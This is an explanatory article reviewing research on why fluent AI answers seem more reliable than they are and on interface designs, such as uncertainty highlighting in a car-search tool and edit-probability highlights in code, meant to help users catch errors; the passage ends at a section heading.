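# Interface designs that stop polished AI answers from seeming more reliable than they are

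## Why a polished answer seems reliable, and how a design that counters this is judged

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Their answers usually have clean grammar, a confident tone and a tidy layout, and they read just as well when they contain an error such as a false date or a dangerous drug dose.

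Presentation quality is how well an answer reads and looks (its fluency, tone, length and layout), regardless of whether it is true. Perceived reliability is how likely a user thinks the answer is to be right. Good presentation can raise the perceived reliability of both right and wrong answers, and researchers have built and tested interfaces meant to weaken this effect. Judging whether such an interface works is harder than it looks, because users who have only become more suspicious of every answer can be mistaken for users who have learned to spot errors.

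### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

Psychologists studied the link between ease of processing and perceived truth long before chatbots existed. They call this ease processing fluency, which Reber and Unkelbach (2010) define in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* as the subjective experience of ease in processing something. The paper describes a 1999 experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a screen, some in strong contrast to the background and some in weaker contrast. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people accepted the low-contrast statements as true at chance level and the high-contrast ones above it, whether or not the statements were actually true. Rhyme has a similar effect. People find "birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "birds of a feather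 flock conjointly".

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why claims that are easy to process seem true. People can check whether a claim is true by comparing it with other knowledge, looking for evidence, or asking who else believes it, but all of that takes work. Judging the claim by how easy it is to process takes less effort, and there is some basis for doing so, since familiar and coherent claims tend to be easier to process. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* compares this to judging how an exam went by how easy it felt. An exam that felt easy probably went well, though not always.

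People notice the ease without noticing where it comes from. In one experiment that Schwarz recounts, a portrait of the singer Nick Cave made people readier to accept that he was alive, and made others readier to accept that he was dead, though it was evidence for neither. The effect goes away when people trace the feeling to an irrelevant cause, for instance when they realise that a text is hard to read only because of its font. In principle, a user who keeps in mind that chatbots always write smoothly should stop counting smoothness as evidence, but this is probably harder to do while reading a plausible answer.

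Relying on ease isn't foolish in general. Reber and Unkelbach defend it with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If the false statements a person meets are as fluent as the true ones, the chance that a fluent statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those the person meets. Most speakers say what they believe, so that share should be well above half, and treating fluent statements as true should be more accurate than guessing. Reber and Unkelbach add that false statements may in practice be less fluent because they clash with what people know, which would make fluency an even better cue, but they had no data to show this.

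If a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, the terms in the same formula cancel again, and polish doesn't help the user find the wrong ones. A user who accepts every polished answer from a model that is right 70% of the time will be right 70% of the time. That is better than chance, so the cue is still justified by Reber and Unkelbach's standard, even though the user catches no errors.

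*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an economic explanation for why polished prose has become a weaker sign of knowledge. Articulate writing used to take schooling and editing, so it was an imperfect sign that the writer knew something, but a model can now produce it for almost nothing. In the study, 81 people read short scholarly-sounding texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and some invented (one traced silk to a fictitious "Hua Dynasty"), and rated them from 0 for completely fabricated to 10 for completely factual. When readers had only the prose to judge by, they gave the fabrications 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the true text in this condition was always about quantum computing and the fabrications were about silk and matcha, so the topic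 may have affected the ratings. The study also excluded people with expert knowledge of the subjects, but it does show that lay readers can fail to tell careful invention from fact.

People can learn to interpret ease of reading differently. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants trained on easy-to-read statements that were false later judged hard-to-read statements to be truer. That training depended on knowing which statements were false, and chatbot users often never find out which answers are wrong. Learning to trust polished answers less than clumsy ones wouldn't help either, because if the model writes everything well, polish doesn't make an answer more likely to be wrong.

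### An early demonstration in machine translation

Machine translation had this problem before chatbots did. Around 2018 the field was moving to neural networks, which wrote more fluently than older systems but sometimes produced smooth text with little relation to the original. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how users' trust was affected by translations that read badly and by translations that read well but were wrong.

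Eighty-nine people in the United States saw five machine translations of news passages, one after another. After each, they rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated their trust again. Everyone's first three translations were good. For the fourth, one group saw another good translation, one saw a clumsy translation that preserved the meaning better than the grammar, and one saw a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. The fifth was the same good translation for everyone.

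Trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation and recovered after the next good one. In the group that saw the fluent but misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.18). Martindale and Carpuat had expected people to react more strongly to learning they had been misled than to a clumsy translation. Even trust in the misleading translation barely changed after people saw the human version (3.00 before, 3.11 after).

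This evidence is suggestive at best. There was only one example of each kind of error, and each group had about 30 people, so a modest loss of trust could have gone undetected. Nobody checked that participants had understood the human translation, so some may never have noticed that the machine had misled them. Some of the trust lost over the clumsy passage was deserved, because it was hard to follow and half of the otherwise attentive readers got its comprehension question wrong. The misleading translation is the worrying case, because it did more harm to readers' understanding but barely reduced their trust in the system.

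### Four kinds of design, and where the doubt comes from

Uncertainty highlighting colours the parts of an answer that score as doubtful on some measure, so that readers look harder at them. Plainer or rougher output removes some of the polish. Designers can add words of doubt, cut explanations whose length alone can raise confidence, or make the text harder to read, which in one experiment made people more likely to catch a trick question. A prompt to check, or checking step, presents a question, a delay or a required action before the user accepts an answer. Style-neutral comparison applies to chatbot rankings. A statistical correction called style control removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from people's votes between answers, so that a model gains less from answers that look good.

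Highlighting needs a signal of uncertainty to drive it, and there are three usual sources.

Generation probability is the probability that the model gave to a token when it produced it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, coloured a token strong red when the logarithm of this probability was below −1 (a probability under about 37%) and pink when it was below −0.5 (under about 61%). This probability applies to the choice of word, so if there are two good ways to phrase a fact, a token may be coloured even when the model has the fact right.

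Another source is the model's stated confidence, in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a score. This is easy to display, but the same model generates it, so it can be fluent but wrong, just as the answer can.

The remaining source is agreement among repeated answers, found by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the replies contradict one another. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten answers to one prompt treated their consistency as a sign of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues automated the comparison with five answers per question, and they acknowledge that it misses errors the model repeats in all five. On 200 test answers, agreement separated false from true with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.92 on questions about recent events, but only three of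 those answers were false.

A weak signal limits any interface that relies on it, so some user studies supply a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues tested a sidebar, designed to be always correct, that showed how many of a text's claims had been verified. Readers with the sidebar rated true texts 8.08 and fabrications 3.93 on average, compared with 6.70 and 5.04 for readers who saw only a "Made with AI" banner. They rightly call the result an upper bound. They also describe the banner as a crude penalty on all AI text, but their averages don't really support this, since true texts scored higher with the banner (6.70) than without any signal (5.78). Here too, the topics differed between conditions.

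A label also may not stop people from judging an answer by how easy it feels to process. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites earlier work in which repetition and explicit advice had additive effects on judgments of truth. In the paper's own first experiment, however, participants relied only on the source's credibility, and pictures made no difference.

### What to measure

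Reliance means using the AI's answer as one's own, and researchers measure it by what people do. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Discrimination is accepting right answers more often than wrong ones, rather than becoming more cautious about all of them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still define and measure good reliance in different ways. They counted seven studies in which the intervention helped, five in which it made things worse and six with no explicit effect.

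Bo and colleagues had 400 participants answer a question alone, see advice from a model, and then answer again. They counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because when the two already agreed, they couldn't see whether the person relied on the advice. They then divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow the advice equally often whether or not it helps them, and a ratio above 1 means they follow helpful advice more often. The three interventions they tested reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people follow the model less in general, even when its advice was helpful.

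Trust is an attitude, and users' trust in a system can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. Asking users whether they trust the system is therefore an unreliable substitute for observing what they do, though it would be much easier. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't much trust, and that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that when people read a model's flawed reasoning, agreement with its conclusion was the strongest influence on trust, and higher trust was associated with detecting fewer errors. A rise in stated trust could therefore mean that users are catching fewer errors.

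Users' confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether a design works. In some of the conditions that Bo and colleagues tested, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Satisfaction should be measured separately too. Highlighting helped participants resist bad advice on the law-school reasoning questions, yet it worsened their opinion of the advice. A company that looked only at ratings would have dropped the highlighting, but if it had looked only at resistance to bad advice, it would have missed a reason why users might switch it off. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors alongside confidence and trust.

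### A worked example

Even behavioural measures can mislead if a study reports only one of them. For example, suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 (70%) right. Users accept 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. Users therefore finish with 785 correct answers, 665 by accepting the AI's answer and 120 by rejecting it.

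Now add a warning that makes people warier. They accept 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 60% | 40% |
| All answers accepted | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 21.3% | 16.8% |
| Final accuracy | 78.5% | 77.5% |

Accuracy has fallen by one point, because users caught 60 more errors but rejected 70 more right answers. It fell even though overreliance dropped by a third and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widened from 35 points to 45.

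The fourth row is what *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls false trust, the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. It also improves here, because it doesn't count the right answers that users rejected. The overall acceptance rate isn't enough to judge a design either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the extreme case of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy can be 100% or 33.3%, depending on which recommendations they reject.

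To get the general condition, let *p* be the share of AI answers that are right, *a* the rate at which users accept right answers and *b* the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Reber and Unkelbach use a formula of the same form for fluent statements, with one acceptance rate for true and false alike. If 90% of the statements are true and people accept 60% of them regardless, accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Letting *a* and *b* differ brings in discrimination. If a design lowers *a* by some amount and *b* by another, accuracy rises only when

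(1 − *p*) × (fall in *b*) > *p* × (fall in *a*)

A design helps overall only if the gain on wrong answers, weighted by their share of all answers, exceeds the loss on right answers, weighted by theirs. In the example, the design gains 0.3 × 20 = 6 points and loses 0.7 × 10 = 7. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, acceptance of wrong answers has to fall more than 2.33 times as far as acceptance of right ones, and this factor rises to 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time. A warning that helps with one model can therefore do harm with a more accurate one, even if users react to it in the same way.

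This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers often show participants far more errors than users would normally meet. Bo and colleagues gave good and bad advice equally often in their reasoning task, and the AI in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* was right half the time. That is a sensible way to collect enough errors to study. But with an AI that is right 50% of the time, the warning in the example would raise users' accuracy from 67.5% to 72.5%, which would look like a clear success in the laboratory. If the AI were right 70% of the time, the same behaviour would slightly lower their accuracy.

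Yes/no questions also make a warning look more useful, because a user who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one. When a question has many possible answers, the user still has to find the right one. If users find it only half the time, the gain in the example shrinks from 60 answers to 30, while the loss of 70 may stay the same. However, the calculation can also understate the warning's value because it treats every final error alike. Accepting a wrong drug dose may be far worse than rejecting a correct one and having to look it up. With the original gain of 60 and loss of 70, the warning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 7/6 times the harm of rejecting a right one.

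## Colouring uncertain figures in an AI search tool

Two experiments about choosing a car produced some of the most encouraging results for uncertainty highlighting. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first compared an AI search tool with an ordinary search engine, then tested whether coloured figures would help people catch the tool's mistakes. The four researchers, all at Microsoft Research, ran the first experiment in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5, then the most advanced model available through OpenAI's API. They used the older GPT-3 for the second because OpenAI didn't provide generation probabilities for GPT-3.5.

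### Choosing a delivery car

Participants imagined that they ran a city delivery service and needed a car that was easy to park but had plenty of room for packages. For each pair of SUVs, they had to pick the one with the higher ratio of cargo space to length, counting the space behind the driver with all the other seats folded down. They had to search at least once before choosing and could search up to ten times. Some used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The others used a tool that answered in prose and showed its working, but couldn't hold a conversation.

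The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each person five pairs. The first four were easy for the model. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give that car's cargo space with the rear seats up.

That slip can reverse the answer. Autoblog's *2020 Toyota 4Runner SR5 4dr 4x2* lists 89.7 cubic feet of cargo space with the seats folded, 47.2 with them up, and a length of 190.2 inches. The paper's sample query compares the 4Runner with the GMC Terrain, which has 63.3 cubic feet with the seats folded and is 182.3 inches long, according to Autoblog's *2020 GMC Terrain SLE Front-wheel Drive*. The correct ratios, in cubic feet per inch, are

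4Runner: 89.7 / 190.2 = 0.472

Terrain: 63.3 / 182.3 = 0.347

With the seats-up figure, the 4Runner scores only 47.2 / 190.2 = 0.248 and loses. The error is hard to see because 47.2 is a real specification of the right car and the division is correct. A careful reader might still wonder why the longer car has so much less room.

People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for search-engine users, and rated the experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10. On the four easy pairs, AI users and search-engine users were about equally accurate (95.3% and 92.3%, not a significant difference). On the fifth pair, only 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search-engine users. Yet the two groups rated the reliability of their results about the same (p = 0.91).

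The query records explain the 47%. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 ended up with a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right car. Participants showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones, and none asked again about a car or a measurement after a wrong answer. Whether they got a wrong answer depended largely on how they asked. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted in the question from the instructions, while all 11 who sent four or more queries got correct answers.

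An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), described the seats-up figure as abnormally small and suggested that comparing it with a familiar object, such as a large garbage bin, might have helped people notice. In preliminary work, the researchers used a prompt that didn't ask the tool to show its working. They changed this after realising that people could spot inconsistencies only if they saw the numbers.

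The experiment can't show how much of this overreliance came from polish. The search engine also gave people links, so they could see who had published a figure and compare it with other sources. Some participants who rated the AI tool as less reliable complained that it cited nothing. A plain, clumsy answer without sources might have misled participants too.

### Adding red and green

In the second experiment, 120 new participants all used the same AI tool, which gave the same text in reply to the same query. Only the colouring of the figures differed. One group saw figures with a generation probability of 50% or less in red and the rest in green. A second group saw only the red colouring, and a control group saw no colours. The software scored only the "47" in a figure such as 47.2, and only the "248" in 0.248. The researchers had piloted schemes with more than two colours, but these worked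 less well.

Generation probability is well suited to figures, because there are fewer ways to write a number than to phrase a fact. If a model splits its probability between 47 and 89, the uncertainty is probably about the measurement, or about which measurement the question asks for.

Each person chose one car from each of three pairs, and again only the last pair was hard. Accuracy on the first two pairs was high in all three groups. The table gives the results for the hard pair and the ratings people gave at the end.

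| | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, hard pair | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Queries per person, hard pair | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Search experience (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Both colour schemes at least doubled accuracy compared with the control group, and both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for red and green, p = 0.02 for red only). The size of the improvements is much less certain. The 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of true effects reasonably compatible with the data), calculated from the reported test statistics, run from about 11 to 53 percentage points for red and green, and from about 5 to 49 for red only. The five-point gap between the two schemes is far too small to show that adding green helps. Even with colours, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car.

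The improvement came mainly from people asking follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison. In the control group, 19 people did this on both the second and third pairs. The tool gave all 19 a right answer on the second pair and a wrong one on the third, but only two (11%) asked a meaningful follow-up question each time. In the two colour groups together, 5 of 24 people (21%) followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 (48%) on the third.

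People with colours checked somewhat more often when the answer was right and much more often when it was wrong. That is better than general suspicion, which would have raised both rates by a similar amount. But the numbers are small, and the 24 and the 31 were not exactly the same people. About half of those who could have seen red figures in their first answer on the hard pair still didn't follow up.

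Checking an answer also has an advantage over simply distrusting it. In the previous section's worked example, a warning lowered overall accuracy because users rejected too many right answers. A user who sees a red figure and searches again can find that it was right after all, and loses only the time spent searching.

Even so, a small loss of accuracy on easy questions could matter. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a 3.6-point loss on its right answers would cancel a 32-point gain on its wrong ones. The experiment couldn't rule out a loss that small, because each group had only about 40 people making two easy choices each.

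The paper's appendix reports that both colour groups took longer than the control group over the hard pair (p < 0.001 for red and green, p = 0.01 for red only), although Jake Hofman, one of the researchers, called the colouring "a simple fix" that left "all other measures unaffected" in a January 2024 talk, *Augmenting Human Cognition and Decision Making with AI*. The extra time was probably worthwhile, since people used it to check. The red-and-green group was also slower on the easy pairs (p = 0.04), where there was usually no error to catch. There was no clear sign of this with red alone (p = 0.53).

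### Whether people liked it less

The paper's abstract says the colouring improves decisions "without affecting other outcomes". The evidence for this on satisfaction is that neither scheme's ratings differed significantly from the control group's. The experience rating was 0.5 points lower with red and green (p = 0.06) and 0.3 lower with red only (p = 0.19). Perceived reliability was 0.1 lower with red and green (p = 0.42) and 0.3 lower with red only (p = 0.06).

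A p-value of 0.06 means that if the colours made no difference to ratings, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, but it doesn't make "no effect" the likely explanation. The confidence interval for red and green runs from roughly no change to a loss of one point on a five-point scale. For red only, it runs from a gain of about 0.2 to a loss of about 0.8.

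The study was also too small to detect a moderate loss reliably. If red and green caused a loss of half a point, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. In the first experiment, AI search beat the ordinary search engine by 1.31 points, so losing half a point would undo more than a third of that advantage. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models.

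To show that the colours don't harm satisfaction, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss would matter and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. If they chose a quarter of a point, they would need more than four times as many participants to get a narrow enough interval, even if the colours had no effect.

The tool made a serious mistake on one of the three pairs, so the control group's reliability rating of 4.1 was arguably too generous, and a lower rating isn't necessarily bad. Participants who saw colours also complained more often about the lack of sources, which suggests that the colours made them think about whether the figures were true. A lower experience rating is harder to defend, and it may matter more than the gain in accuracy to a company deciding whether to ship the feature.

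### How far the result carries

The biggest limitation is how the researchers produced the errors. They put the cars' true measurements into the model's instructions for every query except the first one about the last pair. The model could then copy the right figures, and it generally gave them a high probability. Without the measurements, it often made mistakes, and the researchers had set up the task so that these mistakes would tend to have a low probability. The colours therefore matched the errors far better than they would in ordinary use, where errors often don't have a low probability. Spatharioti and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities don't necessarily reflect how likely a figure is to be correct.

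Supplying the true figures also made checking unusually effective, because anyone who asked a second question about the last pair did so after the model had been given the correct measurements. In ordinary use, a second query to the same model may repeat the mistake. The researchers had set the tool to give identical answers to identical queries, so without the added figures, anyone who repeated the question word for word would have got the same wrong answer. The 58% accuracy therefore reflects both the colours and a second answer that was much better than the first.

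The benefit depends on how accurately the colours mark wrong answers. Suppose they marked only half of them, and people followed up on 48% of the marked ones and 21% of the rest, as they did on the hard and easy pairs. People would check roughly 35% of all wrong answers, compared with 48% if the colours marked every one, and some of those checks wouldn't find the right figure. False alarms could lower the rate further, since people who keep finding that red figures are correct may stop checking them. Participants made only three choices, so the experiment couldn't show whether that happens.

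An error that the colouring misses may do more harm than the same error in a plain answer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume the unhighlighted parts of an answer have been checked. According to the paper, the danger is greatest when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because uncertainty scores based on agreement among answers are then at their lowest. Green makes this worse, because readers could take it as a sign that the false claim is correct. The SUV experiment hardly tested this, since most of its errors were coloured red.

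It also gave people an unusually good reason to check, because they had a choice to make and a search box to use. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, studied people who only had to read and rate answers. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some saw doubtful passages highlighted in orange, with or without confident passages in green. Highlighting lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It also reduced the time they spent on the results, whereas the SUV shoppers searched more.

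Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but none of their participants saw green alone, so the effect of green by itself is unclear. Trust fell more with orange alone than with both colours. This fits the SUV experiment, where red alone had the lower reliability rating, although neither rating differed significantly from the control group's. Li and Aral asked for ratings and set no task with a right answer, so their results don't show whether highlighting would have led people to worse decisions.

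All the gains in the SUV experiment also come from one hard question. The p-values account for differences between people, but they do not show whether colours would work as well on a wrong date or a misquoted law. The researchers expect people to be less interested in checking when a rough figure will do, such as the calories in a food.

Participants received a flat $5 with no bonus for accuracy, so some may have copied the tool's answers without much thought. Random assignment should have spread these participants evenly across the groups, and Spatharioti and colleagues expect the differences between groups to generalise. But someone spending their own money might check the cargo space anyway, so colouring the figure red would help them less.

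Microsoft has since included the design in its guidance for people who build AI products. Its page, *Uncertainty highlighting*, presents the coloured figures as an example of how to convey uncertainty. It also cautions that measures against overreliance "can backfire" and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. That caution is warranted, since word-level colouring did not help in a 2026 medical study.

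## Highlighting the code a programmer is likely to change

The red figures in the car-search experiment matched the errors well, partly because of how the researchers set up the task. In code, generation probability is often a poor guide to errors. When a model names a variable, it may divide its probability among a dozen good options, so the name it picks looks doubtful. It may also give a high probability to a faulty line because similar lines are common in its training data.

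In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the alternative of highlighting code that programmers are likely to change. The study came out as a preprint in February 2023 and later appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

### Two ways to choose what to mark

The researchers gave Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, three easy practice problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers prepare for job interviews. They kept one faulty answer to each. The first problem was to check whether a number has any prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex got the logic broadly right but used syntax that doesn't exist in Python. The second was to write a number in base 7, and the code added a stray "0" to every result. The third was to find the most common word in a paragraph, and the code had two small errors.

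To find out which parts people would change, the researchers asked nine programmers to correct Codex's answers, with six of them working on each answer. A token's edit probability was the share of those six who changed, deleted or disabled it. One set of highlights marked tokens that at least four of the six had edited. The other marked tokens with a generation probability below 0.694, a cut-off that made the two sets about the same size (203 and 205 characters across the three problems).

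The two kinds of highlights marked very different code. The edit highlights marked only the stray "0" in the base-7 answer and only the two errors in the common-word answer. The generation-probability highlights often fell at points where the code could have continued in several ways, such as the start of a function, the words "if" and "return", or a new variable name. They marked one of the two errors in the common-word answer, but also a harmless comment.

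Thirty other programmers then solved all three problems, one without highlights and one with each of the two kinds. All worked for the same large US technology company, and half had more than five years' experience with Python. They had ten minutes per problem and could run unit tests, which are small automatic checks of whether code gives the right results.

### What improved and what didn't

| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability | p-value |
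|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per problem | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 0.009 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Usefulness of the AI's code (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.27 | 4.31 | 0.679 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | < 0.001 |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 0.068 |

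People finished about a minute sooner with edit highlights than with generation-probability highlights (p = 0.003). They finished 40 seconds sooner than with no highlights, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, since 70% of people ran out of time without highlights, compared with 44% with edit highlights.

Edit highlights did not clearly improve correctness. People passed more tests with them, but a study of 30 people can easily produce a gap of that size by chance. The score also depended heavily on speed. On two of the three problems, everyone who finished in time passed every test.

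Participants could also see from the unit tests when something was still wrong. The study therefore shows how quickly people fix an error they know is there, not whether they would have accepted a plausible wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a reduction in overreliance.

Workload and opinions of the code didn't improve significantly either. Thirteen people ranked the tool with edit highlights first, nine preferred no highlights, and eight preferred highlights based on generation probability. These rankings are hard to interpret because people seem to have judged the tools mainly by the code, which differed from problem to problem. Even the edit highlights scored about neutral for usefulness. Some participants said the highlights pointed to the right place but didn't tell them what to change.

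The generation-probability highlights gave no significant benefit over plain code on any measure. One participant found them so frequent that they were "noise, so I completely ignored it". People left 73.9% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 76.8% of the same tokens in plain code. The edit highlights had a much larger effect on editing, with people leaving 35.3% of the highlighted tokens unchanged, compared with 53.5% of the same tokens in plain code.

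Several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct, but their edits don't clearly show this. With edit highlights, they left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens in plain code. This difference may not reflect extra trust in unmarked code, because the 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit highlights would have marked. A rough calculation from the reported rates suggests that without those tokens, the figure for plain code would also be about 87%.

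Highlighting also can't mark code that is missing. In the base-7 problem, deleting the stray "0" was enough to pass the tests, but the program still mishandled a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with edit highlights submitted code with this fault, as did three of ten with generation-probability highlights and two of eleven with no highlights.

### What a highlight should measure

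Programmers need to know which tokens to change. Edit probability, the chance that a programmer will change a token, is a better guide to this than the token's predictability, because people mostly leave harmless choices alone, even unpredictable ones.

However, the study tested edit probability under nearly ideal conditions. Six people had already corrected the same code that participants saw, so the highlights came close to showing exactly where it needed correcting. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is feasible because products such as GitHub Copilot already record how programmers change their suggestions. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting* presents edit highlights as a design example.

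Edit highlights could miss the errors that are hardest to spot in polished code, because programmers can only edit the errors they notice. If a flaw looks plausible enough that most programmers leave it in, a model trained on their edits will learn not to mark it, and more data wouldn't fix this. The highlights could also produce false alarms, since programmers sometimes rename a variable just because they prefer another name.

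Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate directly how much each choice matters. Their coding assistant, HiLDe, collects the model's other candidate tokens at each step. A second model classifies each alternative by whether it would change how the program behaves or only its style. HiLDe then highlights the few points where the choice seems to matter, and users can open a list of alternatives with short explanations. For a line that scrambles passwords for storage, for example, the list includes stronger methods and the reasons they are safer.

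Eighteen programmers did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that ran the same model. The researchers chose tasks on which the model tended to write insecure code, but didn't tell participants to focus on security. Participants left an average of 3.89 vulnerabilities in their code with the ordinary assistant and 2.67 with HiLDe, 31% fewer (p = 0.01). On the password task, every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely.

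People also worked more slowly with HiLDe. The average time before they accepted a suggestion rose from 36 to 76 seconds, and the average task took 8.6 minutes instead of 6.6 (p = 0.053). Their confidence in their solutions hardly differed (4.4 out of 5 with HiLDe and 4.5 without). The paper says that trust in AI-written code was higher with HiLDe, but the average it reports is lower with HiLDe (3.39) than without (3.72).

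The HiLDe study had no group that saw highlights alone, so the explained alternatives may account for much of the benefit. They gave people guidance that some of Vasconcelos's participants had lacked. But the model's own alternatives do not replace outside information. No one using HiLDe fixed a flaw involving symbolic links (files that point to other files), while one person using the ordinary assistant did after consulting documentation.

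### How many claims to mark

Any highlighter has to balance false alarms against missed errors. Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and the highlighter marks 12 claims, 3 of which are wrong. Its precision, the share of marked claims that are wrong, is 25%. A reader who checks only the marked claims finds 3 errors and misses the one among the 28 unmarked claims.

The table shows how this might change if the highlighter marked more or fewer claims, assuming that the reader checks only the marked claims and recognises every error in them.

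| Claims marked | Errors found | Precision | Checks per error found | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 2.5 | 2 of 35 |
| 12 | 3 | 25% | 4 | 1 of 28 |
| 24 | 4 | 17% | 6 | 0 of 16 |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 10 | – |

Increasing the number of marks from 12 to 24 lets the reader find the last error, but it takes 12 more checks. At two minutes per check, that is 24 minutes for one error, which is reasonable for a drug dose but excessive for film trivia. Reducing the number from 12 to 5 saves 7 checks, but the reader misses one more error.

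Whether the highlights help also depends on how many claims the reader would have checked without them. A reader who would have checked only a few benefits, because 12 random checks would find 1.2 errors on average, compared with the 3 errors among the 12 highlighted claims. Random checking would take 30 checks to find 3 errors on average, so a reader who would have checked more than 30 of the 40 claims will probably find fewer errors if the highlights persuade them to check only the marked ones, though they will save time.

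A highlighter based on the measure in *SpanUQ* could miss many errors. The measure compares each claim with 20 other answers from the same model. The score is the share of those answers that contradict the claim, ignoring any that don't mention it. Five annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside sources. A highlighter that marked claims scoring at least 0.5 would mark 291 of them, and 77.7% of those were wrong. Only 8.6% of the other 1,709 claims were wrong, but the highlighter would miss all of these errors, which number about 147 and make up nearly two-fifths of the total. The paper attributes these misses to the model repeating the same false claim across its answers.

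Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would raise the number of marked claims from 291 to 438 and cut missed errors from about 147 to 91. To catch the remaining errors, a highlighter would have to mark claims that the other answers rarely or never contradicted, and about 94% of those claims were correct.

Generating 20 extra answers is slow, so the researchers trained a small model to predict the score from the language model's internal activity while it writes a single answer. They compared it with token entropy, which is related to generation probability and measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. About 186 in every 1,000 claims were wrong. Based on the reported error rates, marking the 200 most doubtful claims in every 1,000 would catch about 102 of these errors with the trained model and 64 with token entropy. Marking the next 200 with the trained model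 would catch only about 37 more.

*SpanUQ* suggests a threshold of about 0.3 for medical or legal review and 0.7 for help with creative writing. It also recommends telling readers that a low score doesn't guarantee a claim is correct, and avoiding visual cues that imply unmarked text has been checked.

### Highlights for professional translators

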